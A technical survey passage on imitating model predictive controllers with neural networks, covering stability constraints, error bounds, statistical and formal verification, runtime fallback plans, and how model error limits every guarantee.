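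Even stable eigenvalues at every recorded state do not guarantee stability, because the matrices change as the robot moves. The two discrete-time loops at the beginning of this section show why. The loop with rows (0, 4) and (0, 0) and the one with rows (0, 0) and (4, 0) are both stable, but a plant that alternates between them takes (0, 1) to (4, 0) and then to (0, 16). A single Lyapunov function that decreases under both loops would rule out this growth.

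The published bound for unknown surroundings is also weak because it contains the factor e^(‖A₁‖t) − 1, where A₁ describes the robot's own error motion. This factor grows exponentially even when A₁ is stable. If ‖A₁‖ is 1 per second, the factor reaches about 22,000 after ten seconds.

### Keeping the clone stable throughout training

If a clone has to run the plant before its training is finished, a certificate for the finished clone does not help. *Safe Output-Regulation Flows for Constrained Optimization via Control Barrier Functions* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the changing gains as a dynamical system that must stay within limits. At each moment, the method finds the direction that would reduce the action error and changes it only as much as needed to keep the gains within the limits. The closer the gains are to a limit, the more slowly they may approach it. Training must start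 from gains that already satisfy the limits, and the engineer can then stop at any time with gains that still satisfy them.

They demonstrated this on a servo that moves an object to a set position. The cloned controller had a stiffness, a damping and a constant offset, and the stability constraint required deviations to decay at a rate of at least 0.5 per unit of time. The published solution implies that an unconstrained fit would have given a stiffness of 0.1 and a damping of 0.5, which is stable but decays at only half the required rate. The constrained clone had a stiffness of 0.25 and a damping of 1, which made it safer by the engineer's standard but less faithful to the demonstrations.

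The exact method solves a small optimisation problem at every moment. An approximation that needs less computation can briefly cross the limits, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to one of its settings. Ren and colleagues suggest tightening the limits by a margin to compensate. The example has only three parameters and simple formulas for stability, so it does not show whether the method is practical for large networks.

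Such constraints can also protect against a bad expert. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) starts from a known safe controller and adjusts each update of the clone's weights to preserve safe behaviour. In a simulation with limited actions, the expert was aggressive and noisy, and failed to stabilise the plant from many starting states. The clone moved towards the expert's behaviour but still stabilised the plant from the starting states that the safe controller could handle.

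Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, alternate each imitation step with several steps that move the network's actions towards a safe set. Under their assumptions, the clone eventually satisfies the safety limits at the training states, but this does not guarantee that it satisfies them between those states. The assumptions did not hold in a simulated racing task. The method still did well there, which Cao and Borrelli attribute to the data it collected during training.

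### When the model is wrong

A constraint based on the wrong plant can do more harm than no constraint. Take the two plants with identical recordings and μ = 0.4. Suppose the engineer is controlling plant 1 but has the model of plant 2. No clone that matches the recordings is stable on both plants, so the constraint excludes every matching clone that is stable on plant 1. Each matching clone it permits multiplies deviations on plant 1 by more than 1.3 per step. The fitting error is zero and the certificate is mathematically correct, so the engineer cannot detect the mistake from either.

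Havens and Hu's robustness constraint protects against errors of a known size, but allowing for large errors also excludes good controllers. On the one-variable plant, an uncertainty of 0.6 in the growth factor limits the gain to between −1.6 and −0.8, which excludes an expert with a gain of −0.7. If the uncertainty is 1 or more, no gain satisfies the constraint.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) states that a stability guarantee is exactly as strong as the bound on the model error. If the bound holds with 95% probability, so does the guarantee. Ordinary demonstrations may not provide such a bound, because recordings of a noise-free linear expert do not identify the plant. Adding noise to the expert's actions can help, provided engineers record both the executed actions, to fit the plant model, and the intended actions, to train the clone.

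## Bounding the error over the whole operating region

A stability constraint acts on the clone during fitting. Control engineers can also fit the clone by any method and then bound its action error at every state in a region, provided they can show that the plant never leaves that region. The on-expert error cannot provide this bound because it is measured only at states the expert visits.

### Boundedness and convergence

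On the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), an expert with gain −0.7 halves the state at every step. Suppose the clone's action differs from the expert's by at most η at every state between −1 and 1. Then

|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(t)| + η

If η is at most 0.5, a state inside the region stays inside it, so the inequality applies again at the next step. Repeating it gives

|x(t)| ≤ 0.5^t |x(0)| + 2η

The state therefore settles within 2η of the target. With η = 0.01, a deviation of 1 shrinks to at most 0.021 in ten steps. For a linear plant with several state variables, J‖B‖ replaces the factor 2, as in the earlier bound for DAgger.

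The result guarantees that the state stays bounded, but not that it converges to the target. For example, if the clone's action is always too large by η, the plant settles at 2η. The target may even be unstable. If the clone's error is 0.6x close to the target and levels off at η further out, small deviations grow by 10% a step at first and then approach 2η.

For the state to converge to the target, the error must vanish there and stay small relative to the state nearby. If the error is at most c|x| near the target, with c below 0.5, each step there multiplies the magnitude of the state by at most 0.5 + c. Engineers can also switch to a simple local controller once the state is close, provided that controller stabilises the plant throughout the interval [−2η, 2η].

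An average error cannot replace η. Suppose a clone copies the expert exactly between −1 and 1, except that it applies u = −0.2x for states from 0.4 to 0.4005. In that band the next state equals the present one, so a run that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.4 and stays there. Over states spread evenly across the region, the clone's mean squared error is only 0.00001, and 1,000 random validation states would all miss the band 78% of the time. The largest error is about 0.2, and a bound based on it correctly allows for the plant ending up 0.4 from the target.

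### Why engineers clone model predictive control

At every step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to find the sequence of actions that minimises a cost within limits on states and actions, then applies only the first action. The planned sequence usually has to bring the plant into a *terminal set*, a small region around the target where a simple controller keeps the plant stable. For linear plants with quadratic costs, engineers can compute the whole control law in advance as a piecewise linear function, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of limits. If the law isn't computed in advance, the optimisation has to run during operation. In a controller for an impact wrench, described below, the optimisation took 116 milliseconds on average but had to finish within one.

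MPC also suits uniform error bounds because engineers can query it at any state where its planning problem has a solution, without running the plant. They can therefore spread the training states over the whole operating region. The data then include the expert's response to large deviations, which rarely occur in demonstrations when the expert controls the plant well.

### An expert that tolerates its clone

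Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, turned this into a complete procedure:

1. Choose a tolerance η and design an MPC that stays stable when every action is off by up to η. Its plans keep a margin from the real limits, and the margin widens along the horizon because errors accumulate.
2. Compute the MPC's actions at many states and train a network on them.
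3. Run the network on the simulated plant from random starting states. A run passes if the network's action stays within η of the MPC's at every state until the plant reaches the terminal set.
4. If too few runs pass, train again.

If the error never exceeds η, their theorem guarantees that the plant stays within its limits and reaches a small set around the target. If η is small enough that this set lies inside the terminal set, the terminal controller can then take over and bring the plant the rest of the way to the target.

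The third step gives statistical evidence. If a share m of p independent runs passes, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with confidence 1 − δ, that the true share is at least

m − √(ln(2/δ) / (2p))

Hertneck and colleagues applied this to a simulated stirred-tank reactor with two state variables, temperature and concentration. The controller had to hold the reactor at an unstable operating point by adjusting the coolant flow. They set η to 0.0051, about 0.3% of the action's range, and trained the network on 1.6 million samples. Of 34,980 test runs, 99.87% passed. Subtracting the margin of 0.87 percentage points gives 99%, so with 99% confidence the clone stabilises the reactor from at least 99% of random starting states. The procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer, and the network ran over 200 times faster than the MPC.

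The expert's design made this possible. With an older way of building in robustness, the tolerance would have been at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could meet. However, the stated confidence is slightly too high, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes a single test of fixed size. The published procedure adds runs or retrains the network until the test succeeds, so a bad clone has several chances to pass.

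### Hardware tests

*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) extended the test to cover the mismatch between model and plant as well as the clone's error. According to the review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), the experiments used a real robot arm, and the controller's model of it had eight state variables and four actions. The clone ran 200 times faster than the original controller and worked well in practice, but the researchers struggled to pass the statistical test at high probability levels.

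More recently, Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025) cloned an MPC for an impact wrench in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, using a model with four state variables and 1.5 million samples. The network computed an action in 0.24 milliseconds on average on a desktop processor, and it ran 1,000 times a second on the tool's microcontroller. The error stayed below 2% of the output range throughout 97.99% of 35,000 simulated runs, which gives a lower bound of 97.1% on the probability of this happening in a run, at 99% confidence.

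Although the test follows Hertneck and colleagues, it supports a weaker conclusion. Benazet and colleagues did not design their MPC to tolerate a 2% error, so a run that passes shows close imitation but does not imply stability. On the real tool, the spring angle at impact settled near 0.16 radians instead of the intended 0.2. They attribute this to a mismatch between the simulation and the hardware, which a test in simulation cannot reveal.

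Vu and colleagues tested their certified steering clone on a physical vehicle that used visual markers to locate itself. The test showed that the clone and its certificate can work together in a complete system, but a few successful drives cannot confirm a claim about every state.

### Replacing the statistical test with dense samples

A limit on how fast the two controllers can change makes it possible to bound the error between samples. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, train on states so dense that every state in the region has a sample within a distance d. Between a state and its nearest sample, the expert's action changes by at most L_MPC·d and the clone's by at most L_NN·d. If the two differ by at most ε₀ at the samples, then everywhere

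clone's error ≤ (L_MPC + L_NN)d + ε₀

This method would detect the faulty clone above. An error of 0.2 inside a band only 0.0005 wide requires a slope of several hundred, but the training procedure keeps the network's slope below a chosen limit.

In a simulated reactor with four state variables, the slopes were 3.15 for the MPC and at most 3.5 for the clone. With these slopes, a tolerance of 0.05, or 10% of the action's range, required a sample within 0.006 of every state, which took 6.4 million samples. Over 16,000 actions in operation, the largest error was 0.0009, far below the tolerance. The clone ran 35 times faster than the MPC and stayed within all limits.

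The certificate depends on an estimate of the MPC's maximum slope. Alsmeier and colleagues measured the slope numerically at 10,000 states, so the true maximum could be higher. An MPC's response changes abruptly at its limits, so the theorem also requires each state to have a nearby sample on the same side of any such change, which dense sampling alone does not ensure.

A larger error tolerance also makes the expert more conservative. In a second example, with a drone moving vertically, the MPC had to tolerate thrust errors of 3 newtons when the thrust could range from −30 to 30. By the end of a 30-step plan, the safety margin had removed about 31% of the permitted altitude range and about 37% of the permitted velocity range. This MPC assumes that nothing corrects the errors during the plan, so they grow by 5% a step.

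### Verifying the trained network

Formal verification searches for the trained network's worst-case error. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) shows how to compute the largest difference between clone and MPC exactly. A rectified linear unit outputs either zero or its input, so a binary variable can represent which applies. The optimality conditions of an MPC with a linear model and quadratic cost can be encoded in a similar way. A solver maximises the difference over all states in the region, and engineers can then compare the result with the MPC's tolerance. The paper also gives a direct test of stability, which accepts more clones but takes more computation, and demonstrates the methods on a power converter.

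#### Lyapunov certificates

A verifier can also check the closed loop without comparing the clone with its expert. The engineer supplies a Lyapunov function V, which may be a second neural network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the check for a box of states. From every state in the box where V is below a chosen level, the next state must lie in the box and V must fall by a fixed fraction. If the check passes, the plant cannot leave the region of the box where V is below that level.

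The verifier, α,β-CROWN, proves this for infinitely many states by *bound propagation*. It bounds each operation above and below by simple functions, then combines these into bounds for the whole expression. One example is proving that the earlier clone, u = −0.7 tanh(x), shrinks the state of the one-variable plant from every starting point between 1 and 2. With constant upper and lower limits for each term, the next state is at most 2.4 − 0.53 = 1.87. This is above 1, the smallest starting state, so the check is inconclusive. Halving the interval is not enough, but with four equal pieces, the upper bound on the next state from each piece is below that piece's lower end, which proves the claim.

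Splitting a region until the bounds are tight enough is called *branch and bound*. α,β-CROWN needs fewer splits because it encloses each operation between linear functions of the state. In the example, linear bounds reflect that 1.2x and tanh(x) depend on the same x, so the interval doesn't need splitting. α,β-CROWN can also process tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor.

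The software returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Falsified" means it found a state that violates the condition. This rules out the proposed Lyapunov function, but another one might still prove the same clone stable. "Unknown" usually means the software ran out of time. Li and colleagues also show how to include every disturbance up to a given size in the check.

#### How many state variables verification can handle

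Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, prove that checking a piecewise linear Lyapunov network is co-NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Their software divides the state space into the pieces on which the Lyapunov network is linear and checks each piece separately. For a simulated two-link robot arm with four state variables and a neural controller, finding and certifying a Lyapunov function took 53 minutes. The final check alone took 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN reached its one-hour limit on the same problem. They also certified an epidemic model with ten state variables and no neural controller in 77 seconds.

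Unlike the arm's controller, the network in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) is a clone. It imitates an MPC that steers a quadrotor, modelled as a linear system with six state variables, around two obstacles. The method bounds all the states the quadrotor can reach over several steps, to check that it avoids the obstacles and arrives at its target.

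*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) certified a controller for a system with ten state variables, also a quadrotor. The controller was trained to be certifiable, not to copy an expert. The certificate guarantees that nearby runs converge inside a verified region. Some simulated runs left that region, then returned and followed the intended path, although the certificate did not guarantee this.

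| Source | System | Clone of MPC? | State variables | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hertneck and colleagues | Simulated reactor | Yes | 2 | Statistical test |
| *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* | Real arm | Yes | 8 | Statistical test |
| Benazet and colleagues | Real impact wrench | Yes | 4 | Statistical test of imitation |
| Alsmeier and colleagues | Simulated reactor | Yes | 4 | Error bound with an estimated slope |
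| *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* | Simulated quadrotor | Yes | 6 | Bounds on reachable states |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Simulated arm | No | 4 | Lyapunov certificate |
| *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* | Simulated quadrotor | No | 10 | Certificate of convergence between runs |

### What a passed check establishes

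The clone that gets stuck at 0.4 has a validation loss of almost zero, but this means only that its average error is small on states like those in the validation set.

A statistical test in the style of Hertneck and colleagues would count a run as failed if it enters the faulty band, which happens from 0.075% of random starting states. With their number of runs, the clone would very probably meet a 99% requirement, and correctly so, since it reaches the target from more than 99% of starting states. But the percentage applies only to starting states drawn as in the test, and a machine that always starts at 0.8 would fail every time.

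Certifying higher percentages quickly requires many more runs. To certify 99.9% with 99% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality, engineers need at least 2.6 million runs, even if every run passes. A stricter test that permits no failures needs only about 4,600, but a clone that fails once in 1,000 runs would almost certainly fail it.

A sound formal verifier would not certify the faulty clone, because the verifier's bounds have to cover the band. A certificate holds for every state in the region, including rare ones, but only for the plant model used in the calculation. A uniform error bound also limits how far the clone departs from its expert, but a clone can satisfy a Lyapunov certificate or a stability constraint and still imitate its expert poorly.

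### Falling back on a trusted plan

Engineers can avoid proving anything about the clone by checking its proposals during operation. In Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, the clone proposes a whole sequence of actions, as MPC does. At every step, the controller does the following:

1. Simulate the proposed sequence on the plant model. Accept it only if it respects all limits and ends in the terminal set.
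2. Compare its cost with that of a backup plan, and choose the cheaper one. If the proposal failed the first check, use the backup.
3. Apply the first action of the chosen plan.
4. Build the next backup from the remaining actions, plus one action from the terminal controller.

For example, if actions are limited to between −1 and 1, no controller can bring the earlier plant back from a state of 5 or more. At a state of 4, the clone proposes a sequence that starts with 0.5. The simulation predicts a next state of 5.3, from which the plant cannot return, so the controller rejects the sequence. If the backup plan starts with −1, the state moves to 3.8.

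If the model is exact and the first backup plan is valid, the plant stays within its limits and converges to the target however bad the clone is. The backup always satisfies the limits, and choosing the plan with the lower objective value makes that value fall at every step until the plant reaches the target. Simulating a sequence once takes far less time than optimising it. On two simulated benchmarks, the method was between ten and 10,000 times faster than MPC, and the same networks violated limits when they ran without the check. If the check usually rejects the clone's sequences, however, the plant mostly follows old plans and the clone contributes little.

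### Limits

As the number of state variables grows, dense sampling becomes impractical first. The 6.4 million points for the four-variable reactor correspond to about 50 per dimension, and the same density in ten dimensions would require about 10¹⁷ points. Bound propagation avoids a fixed grid but also splits the state space. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* uses mixed-integer methods and leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work. Statistical tests scale better because the number of runs they need does not depend on the dimension, but training a network to the required tolerance is still harder for larger plants.

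Camera images are a more serious obstacle. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels gives the network 10,000 inputs, and a proof about the closed loop also needs a model of which images each state can produce. Yarbrough and colleagues tested TaxiNet, a network that guides a taxiing aircraft by camera, but the version they used had only two inputs. They divided it into its linear pieces but did not certify the stability of an aircraft.

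A human expert has no known tolerance η and cannot be asked for an action at millions of states, so the methods that compare clone and expert do not apply. A Lyapunov certificate is still possible in principle, because it needs only the trained network and a plant model, but such a model is usually unavailable for a robot that handles varied objects through contact.

All the guarantees, including the runtime check, depend on the model. Suppose the growth factor of the plant with limited actions is really 1.3 instead of the modelled 1.2. No controller can recover the plant from a state above 3.33, but a plan from a state of 4 still passes the simulation. The simulated next state is 3.8, while the plant actually moves to 4.2.

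The design can account for a known bound on the model error. In the first example of this section, allowing the growth factor to be anywhere between 1.1 and 1.3 changes the guarantee from 2η to 2.5η. The Lyapunov stability benchmark in the 2026 neural network verification competition models a quadrotor's dynamics with a trained network. As *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) explains, this leaves only rectified linear units for the verifiers to handle. A successful proof therefore applies to the learned quadrotor, and extending it to a real one requires a bound on the difference between them.
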